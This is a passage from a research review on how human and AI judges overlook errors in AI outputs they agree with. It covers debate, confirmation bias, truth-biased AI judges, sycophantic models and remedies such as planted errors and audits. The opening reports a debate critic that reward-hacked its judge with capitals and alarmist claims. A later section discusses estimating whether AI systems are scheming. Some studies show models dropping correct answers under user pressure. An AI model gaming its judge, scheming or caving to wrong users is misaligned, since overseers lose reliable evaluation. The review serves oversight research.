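The critic also learned to fool the judge. In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe how the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. In early runs with no length limit, the critic won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave the critic less room to explain a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues mention similar work by Wells and others, in which the solver became more accurate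 but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

A critic that persuades people by sounding alarmed might still lead them to reject more of the errors that fit their beliefs. But it would do so by making them more willing to reject any answer, so they would also reject more correct ones.

Debate can also make verdicts worse when both debaters are wrong. Elasky and Nakasako found that these debates changed 21% of AI judges' verdicts, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. When the judge read speeches from two AIs that did not respond to each other, only 4.6% of verdicts changed. They think the exchange of objections leads the judge to conclude that one side must be right. Something similar could happen with human judges if both AIs had picked up a popular misconception in training. Each AI would attack the other's answer without questioning the belief they shared with the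 judge.

### More scrutiny or more information

An opponent could correct a judge's mistake by making her examine the claim more carefully or by telling her something she didn't know. If it only tells her something new, debate would do little about faults the opponent doesn't mention, even ones the judge could easily have found herself.

Most of the evidence fits the second explanation better. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the persuasion strategies in their debates. The debaters brought up conflicting evidence on about 67% of claims but pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies on only 7–8%. In one of Carro and colleagues' debates about supersonic flight, the truthful AI mentions that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. Someone who had never heard of Concorde could change her mind on learning this without examining either side's reasoning more closely.

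Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. They proposed this to explain why people gained more from debate than AI judges did, but earlier research is also consistent with it. They report that debate helped in experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone, though that comparison used AI judges. In the detective debates, both sides worked from the same fixed set of facts, and people did little better than guessing.

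There are also some signs of closer scrutiny. In both human studies, judges mostly kept their correct answers when an AI argued against those answers, so they were not simply accepting every new objection. In the detective study, people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may have examined the case more carefully, or they may have had an easier case in which the physical evidence was clear.

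None of these researchers measured whether an opponent made judges spend longer on the answer they believed or think of more objections to it. So far, it seems more likely that debate helps mainly by giving judges objections they would not have thought of. That may be enough for some tasks. If an opposing AI had looked up the citations in the Alabama motions and failed to find them, the partner could have confirmed this in a minute.

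Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving one group of judges a debate and another group the same facts as a neutral list. Both groups would also read the same flawed argument for an answer they already believed, and neither the debate nor the list would reveal the flaw. If an opponent makes people check more carefully, the judges who read the debate should find the flaw more often.

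## Reviewing an AI's answer without an opponent, and using AI judges instead

Most people who review AI outputs read one answer from a system they expect to be right, then decide whether to accept it without seeing a debate. In the earlier single-adviser experiments, the adviser was wrong about half the time, so someone who always deferred to it would do no better than a coin toss. If a model is right three times in four, someone who always defers to it will be too, and can only do better by spotting some of its mistakes.

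*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this more common case. The researchers chose questions about law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language) because few participants would know the answers. Most participants therefore had no firm opinion for the AI to agree with, but they expected it to be right because the researchers had told them it usually was.

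### Questioning a model that is usually right

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. They gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and then answered again. The researchers asked them not to look anything up. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the model's 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers. On average, the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%.

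Participants showed some judgment, because they moved only about half as far toward the model's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's original answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they failed to accept about 18% of its right answers. Together, the two rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6.

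Even this overstates how well they found errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model itself supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or worked out the answer from what the model told them. The other 12 were mostly slips and lucky guesses. Questioning therefore exposed about a fifth of the model's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would work less well on a model whose false answers are consistent.

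Half of the participants also read an AI-written argument for each option before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were clearly more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

However, their probabilities were less accurate. The Brier score, which measures the squared gap between stated probabilities and the truth, was 0.376 for this group and 0.329 for the others (lower is better). The others were more confident in the model, which improved their score because the model was usually right. With a less reliable model, the group that read both arguments might have scored better.

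### Research that raises confidence in wrong answers

The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 questions. For each one, they gave an initial probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and gave a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and answered one last time. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions.

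Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up when checking its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did worse (72% against 74%), and the difference was statistically significant.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than anyone in the larger group, while two others scored only 50% and 58.3%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved people's scores toward its own score of 75%, helping those who were weaker at research and holding back those who were stronger. This is only suggestive, because the group of ten was tiny and people weren't randomly assigned to it.

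Most worryingly, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, where participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims.

One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed only in the word for "cry". GPT-4's list of things to look up included whether the first four words, which were the same in both translations, were correct. Someone who confirmed that they were would have verified part of GPT-4's explanation but learned nothing about which translation was right. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions on these lists were likely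 to usefully guide a non-expert's research.

If this explanation is right, a reviewer with no prior opinion can still become lenient, by adopting the AI's answer as her own belief and then checking it as leniently as she would any other belief she holds. But online sources may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, in which case even an impartial reviewer would become more confident in the wrong answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have a large group investigate the same questions without seeing the AI's answers, then compare how often that group and the reviewers who saw the answers settled on the wrong option.

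### How much reviewers already knew

An earlier experiment had been more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a language model did better than either the model or people working alone on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and QuALITY, a reading test. The results seemed to show that people could find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

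Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and proposed a simpler explanation for the MMLU result. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and a model is right 75% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. With this strategy, she scores 82.5% (30% + 0.75 × 70%) without finding a flaw in any of the model's answers. Her advantage over the model disappears if it is later able to answer every question she can.

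In support of this, they found that people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before answering an MMLU question correctly and 5.6 before answering one incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning the model exposed its mistakes, we might expect longer conversations to lead to better answers.

However, people probably ask more about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway, so questioning may still have helped. The pattern was also absent from the reading test, where the averages were 4.53 and 4.54. Prior knowledge probably contributed to the earlier success, but the reanalysis doesn't establish how much.

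Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than simply showing them a modern model's preferred answer and its reasons.

### Research that nobody can quickly test

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers work where nobody knows them. Under the plan it examines, AI agents would do a growing share of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each generation of agents would help assess whether the next one was safe. The final product would be an estimate of the chance that the new system is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

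Researchers can't safely test such an estimate by putting the system where it could do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much it reveals about the system's behaviour in use. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgment on such questions is systematically flawed. Physicists long believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea. But if a safety assessment is wrong, developers might release a dangerous system before anybody discovers the mistake.

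A set of papers that are each sound could also mislead reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all support the new system's safety but rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer initially sees a 50% chance that the system is scheming, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. Ten independent papers would lower the chance of scheming to about 0.1% (1 in 1,025), but if the shared theory means that all ten together are worth no more than one, the chance falls only to 33%.

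A reviewer's approval doesn't show that this kind of research is right, because training on human approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would not. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

Bowkis and colleagues note that reviewers share biases and may have to rush through large amounts of AI-written research. They don't discuss what happens when reviewers hope for a particular conclusion. Recchia and colleagues touch on this when they consider someone checking whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. This reviewer may lean toward believing the model before seeing any evidence, partly because of its record on other tasks and "institutional incentives favoring positive outcomes".

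The consequences for training have to be inferred. A company that has spent heavily on a new system would presumably like to hear that it is safe. Suppose a reviewer there catches 30% of the errors that make the system look too safe and 60% of those that make it look too dangerous. Suppose also that an AI agent starts with 50 bad research habits of each kind, and that each round of training removes the habits the reviewer catches. After three rounds, the agent still has about 17 habits that make systems look too safe and three that make them look too dangerous. It makes far fewer mistakes, but 84% of its remaining bad habits favour the conclusion the company hoped for.

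Nobody seems to have tested this on safety researchers, and some of them may have the opposite bias, since a person whose job is to find dangerous behaviour may welcome a report of it. In the trial by Emerson and her colleagues, journal reviewers caught fewer errors in a paper with a positive finding, and in AI safety a positive finding might be that a system is scheming.

Checking a welcome safety assessment could be worthwhile even if it is probably right, because the loss from releasing a dangerous system could be enormous. But if the assessment is wrong, a check may be very unlikely to find the error in this kind of research.

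### How readily AI judges believe what they read

An AI judge has no budget or career that depends on the verdict, and it can read far more than a person can, but it may have its own biases. Lie-detection research offers one way to measure them, since language models also show truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgments of whether messages were honest. People judged 59–64% of the messages honest, depending on the instructions, while the AI models judged 67–99% honest.

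Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, tested eight newer models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. Models trained to reason step by step judged 59% of the reviews honest on average, compared with 71% for the others. But one reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, judged 92.5% honest under a neutral instruction.

The table shows two of the models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The last two columns use the earlier formulas, with a fake review as the error to catch.

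| Model and instruction | Fake reviews caught | Genuine reviews rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, neutral | 33% | 8% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, told the review might be deceptive | 43% | 26% | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| o3, neutral | 59% | 25% | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| o3, told the review might be deceptive | 75% | 26% | 1.32 | −0.02 |

Under the neutral instruction, o3 and Haiku could tell fake reviews from genuine ones about equally well, but Haiku had a much higher threshold for rejecting one. Mentioning deception lowered both models' thresholds. It also seems to have made o3 better at telling the reviews apart and Haiku worse, but with only 100 reviews of each kind, these last two changes could be due to chance.

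An AI judge's bias toward belief can also reverse. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, describes 12 experiments by David Markowitz and colleagues in which an AI judged recordings of people. In one, the AI correctly classified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. It called most statements lies, whether or not they were true, and could barely tell the two apart (d′ of about 0.2). When people talked about their friends, the same AI judged 71.7% of the statements honest, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, and stronger models may do better. Still, a developer can't assume that a judge's bias on one kind of material will carry over to another.

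These tests are about whether a speaker is honest, not whether a judge is more lenient toward claims that match its own beliefs. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) offers slightly more relevant evidence. A Mistral model asked to detect deception rarely mentioned an intention to deceive and relied mainly on whether statements seemed factually accurate. When it mistook deceptive texts for honest ones, it often cited their consistency and coherence. If its explanations reflect how it reached its verdicts, it would tend to accept falsehoods that fit what it has learned, as human readers do when nothing conflicts with their knowledge. The AI whose work it judges may also share its mistaken beliefs, especially if the two had similar training.

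### Whether AI judges give in to the user

An AI judge can also adopt its user's beliefs. Wu adapted the experiment with swapped choices for 15 language models. Each model compared two responses, picked one and gave its reasons. Wu then thanked it for preferring the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected this error, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4–33% of the time.

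In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but wrote that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, without giving any argument about either response. A coding error spoiled this condition for two models. In the other 13, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. Most of these models could evidently keep track of their choice but dropped it when the user disagreed.

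A reviewer who tells such a judge her opinion will therefore learn little from its agreement.

In Wu's test, however, the user always argued for the response the model had rejected, whether or not it was better, so changing its choice could have been an improvement. This is especially so because people often disagree about which response in these pairs is better. To find out whether a model can tell good corrections from bad ones, researchers have to challenge it both when it is right and when it is wrong.

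Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *Correction or Manipulation?*, drawing on the theory of epistemic vigilance. They chose questions that each model consistently got right or consistently got wrong, mostly from exams in fields such as law, health, science and mathematics. A simulated user then pushed the model toward a wrong answer or the right one, using the same kinds of message in both cases. Sensitivity (d′) here measures how much more readily a model gives way to a user who is right than to one who is wrong.

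OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro did best, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. They gave in to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. Three small Ministral models did so in 53–81%, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 55–97% and Llama 3.3 70B in 96–100%. These five models also accepted at least 79% of correct challenges, so they would have scored well on a test that measured only willingness to correct mistakes. The question sets may have differed in difficulty, which could affect the sensitivity estimates, but the differences between models are large.

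More forceful wording had little effect, except that it made the two GPT-6 models less likely to give way. Naming a textbook had more effect, although the user didn't say what was in it and the model couldn't look it up. Five of the seven models gave way more readily to a citation than to plain disagreement, and four became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. When the user was wrong, the textbook was made up, like some of the citations in the Alabama case.

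Models that abandoned correct answers in an argument did not always break rules when they had to act. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five models never broke this rule, including Llama, which had abandoned almost every correct answer under pressure. The models had a clear rule and a system message that showed whether the user was verified. An AI judge usually has no comparable rule or message to rely on when an answer is disputed.

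Basta and colleagues also instructed three of the models to change an answer only for an argument or fact that held up when rechecked. With this instruction, Llama changed its answer for wrong users who claimed authority 11% of the time instead of 97%, but it accepted corrections from users who were right only 38% of the time instead of 99%. It got better at telling right users from wrong ones in some conditions, partly because it had previously agreed with almost everyone. GPT-6 Luna also changed its answer less often for both groups, but got no better at telling them apart.

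## Ways to make reviewers check what they agree with

A remedy can make human reviewers reject more outputs without making them better at finding the wrong ones, which is how the instruction to GPT-6 Luna failed. Many remedies also come from research on people who defer to an AI too readily, and may do little about an error that the reviewer and the AI share.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

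A reviewer who writes down her own answer first has something to compare the AI's answer with. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to use witness testimony to rate three defendants' probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also assessed each case, and its assessment of the last one contradicted the testimony. Among people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% gave the answer that fitted the testimony, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards.

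But the advantage didn't last. When the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change it, only 43% ended up with the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group at the same step. Of the 74 people who had judged first, only ten accepted the wrong assessment outright, while 32 settled on "medium". In a second experiment with 260 people, judging first again made no clear difference to people's answers once they had seen the AI's assessment.

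Experts may hold on to their first answers more firmly. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had radiologists look for 33 possible findings in animal X-rays. Some saw the AI's results immediately, and others recorded a diagnosis first. The second group changed only 70 of 10,560 findings after seeing the AI's results. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, they were right slightly more often than the first group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%), but slightly less often when it was right (94% against 96%). *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same drawback in other studies, where experts who answered first made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

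At least 65 of those 70 changes were to findings the AI and the radiologist had disagreed on. Answering before seeing the AI's answer seems to reduce deference, but if the AI then gives the same answer, it appears to confirm the reviewer's own. The clinicians in the skin-cancer study answered first and still kept most of the mistakes that the AI repeated.

A reviewer's first answer is still worth recording, because it shows which outputs are congenial and lets somebody work out how often she is wrong. She needs to know that to notice an AI that agrees with her too often. But the AI should not see her answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model. One group of doctors diagnosed each case and then pasted their answers into the AI along with the case description. The AI had instructions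 to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view. Even so, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of a sample of 29 cases, compared with 3% of matched cases when it had not seen any doctor's answer.

The doctors who answered first scored 82% overall and those who consulted the AI first scored 85%, but the difference was not significant. The echoing may have done little harm in this trial because the AI was good at the task, but it made the AI's agreement much weaker evidence that a doctor was right. A hospital could easily avoid this by giving the AI the case without the doctor's answer and comparing the two answers afterwards.

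### Considering the opposite

Reviewers can ask themselves whether they would accept the same evidence if it supported the opposite conclusion. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments on reducing the bias that Lord, Lepper and Ross had found in their 1979 death-penalty experiment. One examined how people assess new evidence about social issues, and the other how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Telling people to consider the opposite corrected their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and so did giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

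This may be because most people think they are already being fair, so asking them to be fair doesn't change what they do. Considering the opposite gives them a specific comparison to make. The Alabama partner could have asked himself whether he would have trusted the same citations if the prisoner's lawyers had used them against him, and he would presumably have looked them up.

A related method is to have reviewers list reasons a suggested answer might be wrong. In anchoring research published in 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against a number they were given were less influenced by it. An AI's estimate can also act as an anchor. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave the AI's number a weight of 0.44 in their final estimates, compared with 0.55 for their own independent estimates.

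Neither method helps a reviewer who knows too little to think of arguments against the claim. An AI can supply those arguments, as it did in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, where some participants read a case for each answer.

People also have to remember to use the method. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports mixed results from teaching clinicians to reason deliberately when intuition is likely to mislead them. Trained mental-health professionals made fewer errors on written cases, but similar training did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based ones. Putting the question on the review form may be more reliable.

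### Interfaces that make people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

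The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| Questions | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs found the right ingredient more than three times as often as those who saw the suggestion immediately, but they still did much worse than people without an AI. They also seem to have rejected more good suggestions, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. They found the system more complex. The forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, and those people trusted and liked them less than the simpler designs.

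Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three forcing designs tested reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The group that examined assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, significantly fewer than the group that imagined changes, which overlooked the most. Neither group differed significantly from the one that did no exercise.

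The second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, exactly reversed the four groups' ranking by accuracy. It also reversed which tasks people did better on. A coding mistake could explain both reversals, so it is unclear whether examining assumptions helped or hurt accuracy.

None of these experiments separated outputs people agreed with from those they didn't. A delay may give a reviewer time to form her own view, but if the AI then agrees with her, the delay gives her no reason to doubt it.

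Making checks easier may work better than making acceptance harder. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A legal AI could link each citation to the full text of the case, so a lawyer would notice a missing case as soon as she clicked.

Designers can also leave out the recommendation, so the reviewer has no conclusion to agree with. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental-health emergencies. Recommendations from a biased AI made both groups choose the police more often when the emergency involved an African-American or Muslim man. When the AI gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, participants kept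 to the unbiased decisions they made without AI advice. But this design might let reviewers keep mistaken decisions too.

### Hiding the user's view from raters

When people compare AI responses for training, they can usually see what the user thinks. Developers could rewrite the prompt to hide this. For example, if a user writes, "I've read that we only use ten per cent of our brains, so how do I unlock the rest?", raters could instead see "How much of the brain do people use?" They wouldn't know what the user wanted to hear, so they couldn't reward a response for saying it.

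A rater who believes the myth would still prefer the response that repeats it. Having different people write the prompts and rate the responses, as in an untested conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, has the same limit. Their penalty for agreement would avoid this problem, but only if developers could tell which users are wrong.

Hiding the view also removes information that raters may need. They can't judge advice about a quarrel without the user's account of it, or feedback on an essay without knowing what the essay argues. Independent raters know less than the user about what would have been useful. Developers also usually have to pay them, whereas users often vote on answers to their own questions for free.

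Developers could also hide the AI's preference. Recchia and colleagues' ideal debate judge has no prior leaning and does not know which answer the model favours. Hiding the preference would stop a judge from deferring to the model, but she could still favour the answer she already believed.

### Pairing reviewers who hold opposed beliefs

One reviewer may agree with an output that another disagrees with. Suppose two reviewers, like the invented one, catch fewer errors in outputs they agree with. They read the same output separately, and an objection from either is enough to reject it. Suppose also that their decisions are independent, so one is no more likely to miss an error when the other misses it.

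| Reviewers | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One who agrees with the output | 30% | 5% | 1.12 |
| One who disagrees | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| Two who agree | 51% | 10% | 1.32 |
| One of each | 72% | 24% | 1.29 |

The mixed pair catches the most errors, but only because it rejects outputs more readily. It is no better than the like-minded pair at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. In practice it might be better at this, because people who share a belief probably miss many of the same errors, and someone with the opposite belief may know a fact that shows an output is wrong.

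No experiment seems to have tested such pairs on AI outputs. They would double the reviewing time, and an organisation would have to ask its staff about their beliefs, which may be intrusive when the subject is political. It might also struggle to find anyone who disagrees with a popular misconception. It would be better to let any reasoned objection trigger a check against an outside source than to settle differences by vote, since the juries that Carro and colleagues assembled did badly when most of their members started with the wrong belief.

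Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first, an AI should then point out possible mistakes, and a human auditor or committee should examine any discrepancies. This would help with disagreements, but the auditor would never see a mistake that the person and the AI had both made.

### Planting errors and giving feedback

Reviewers may also stop noticing errors because they rarely see any. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported that people searching pictures for a target missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare. Airport screeners face the same problem because few bags contain weapons. Some X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into scans of real luggage and show the screener afterwards whether she caught them.

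UK AISI's research agenda on cognitive science raises the same concern about people who audit the work of AI agents. Almost everything the auditors see will be fine, which makes it hard to keep paying attention. UK AISI is looking for ways to counter this.

To make a reviewer check what she agrees with, planted errors would have to be in outputs she agrees with. An organiser could find a correct output that matches the reviewer's recorded first answer, then add a fault to the supporting material, such as an invented citation. If she accepted the output, feedback would show her that a conclusion she rightly believed had false support. Errors planted only in surprising outputs might teach her to check those even more carefully and the rest less.

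If one output in 20 contained a planted error, reviewers would do about 5% more work, and somebody would have to make sure no planted errors reached a user. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the organiser's style of error. And because planting makes errors seem more common than they are, reviewers could reject more correct outputs, so the feedback should cover false alarms too.

The organiser also has to be right about what counts as an error. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured how often people accepted an AI's wrong reading of medical images. The rate was 15.6% with the dataset's original labels as the answer key. It fell to 11.4% without the 23 ambiguous images, and to 7.8% when independent radiologists' readings replaced the original labels. An organiser with a faulty answer key could tell a reviewer that she had missed an error when she had correctly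 accepted a good output.

### Auditing a sample of agreements

A reviewer who checks only disagreements can't tell how often the AI is wrong when it agrees with her. In the earlier example, an AI that echoed her on half of 1,000 questions agreed with her on 830, with 165 errors, and disagreed on 170, with 35 errors. Suppose she has time to check 170 answers and catches every error in them. She would find 35 errors by checking all the disagreements and about 34 by checking answers at random, because a fifth of all the answers are wrong.

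With random checks, she would find almost as many errors and could also estimate how often the agreements are wrong. The sample would include about 141 agreements, about 28 of them wrong, so her estimate would be roughly 20%, give or take about six percentage points.

But if the AI doesn't echo her, checking answers at random finds fewer errors than checking disagreements. In that case, the 340 disagreements contain 70 errors and the 660 agreements contain 30. On average, checking 170 disagreements finds 35 errors, while checking 170 answers at random finds 17. The table also includes a compromise in which she checks 50 randomly chosen agreements and 120 disagreements.

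| How she uses 170 checks | Errors found, half-echoing AI | Errors found, independent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements only | 35 of 200 | 35 of 100 |
| All answers at random | 34 of 200 | 17 of 100 |
| 50 agreements, 120 disagreements | 35 of 200 | 27 of 100 |

If the AI is independent, she finds eight fewer errors with the compromise than by checking only disagreements, but she also learns which kind of AI she has. Among the 50 agreements, she should find about two errors if the AI is independent and about ten if it echoes her. If she concludes that it echoes her whenever she finds six or more, she will be wrong at most about 5% of the time with either AI. She can then decide how to divide her next 170 checks.

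The audit works only if the checks don't depend on her beliefs. Suppose she just rereads the answers and finds only a fifth of the errors she shares with the echoing AI. She would estimate that 4% of agreements are wrong, when the true figure is 20%. An accurate audit of the independent AI would give 4.5%, so the echoing AI would look slightly better.

### The cost of too much suspicion

If the hypothetical reviewer judged outputs she agrees with as strictly as those she disagrees with, she would catch twice as many of the errors in them. But for each extra error she caught, she would also reject 4.5 more correct outputs if a tenth of outputs are wrong, and about 50 more if only one in a hundred is wrong. This could still be worthwhile if a missed error might kill someone, but hardly if it would only leave a clumsy sentence in a memo.

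Extra suspicion does less harm if doubtful outputs are checked again instead of discarded. Suppose, as before, that a check takes 10 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and that each error takes 100 minutes to repair later. If 1,000 agreeable outputs contained 100 errors, the more suspicious reviewer would send 165 more outputs to be checked, which would take 1,650 minutes and save 2,400 minutes of repairs. If they contained only ten errors, the extra checks would take about 1,500 minutes and save 240.

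Other people may suffer the consequences of a reviewer's mistakes. If her managers blame her only for errors she lets through, she has reason to reject anything doubtful, while somebody else deals with the delay. For example, a patient might have an unnecessary biopsy because a doctor distrusted a correct "benign" result. If her managers mainly want work finished quickly, she has reason to approve doubtful outputs, and the errors harm the people who rely on them.

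Preference raters who are too suspicious of agreement would mostly harm users who are right. They might choose responses that contradict these users, and a model trained on those choices could become needlessly argumentative. To avoid this, rater training should include cases where agreement is the right response.

### Untested remedies in UK AISI's agenda

UK AISI asks in its agenda whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to confident raters, combining several people's ratings, or letting raters discuss their preferences first. Carro and colleagues tested versions of all three on people judging debates, but the judges chose between two statements, and nobody trained a model on their verdicts.

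The agenda does not mention asking raters to consider the opposite, separating them from prompt authors, or pairing people with opposed beliefs. Researchers could add any of these to an ordinary rating task. They would need to record each rater's beliefs beforehand and include both correct and incorrect responses that match those beliefs. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a remedy had made raters better at spotting errors or just more suspicious.

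UK AISI also asks whether giving raters more time to reflect would improve ratings enough to make up for having fewer of them. It cites research suggesting that people should decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard, and spend their time on the ones in between. That is sensible if people can tell which choices are easy. But a false answer that a rater already believes will probably feel easy, so she may spend the extra time on other answers.
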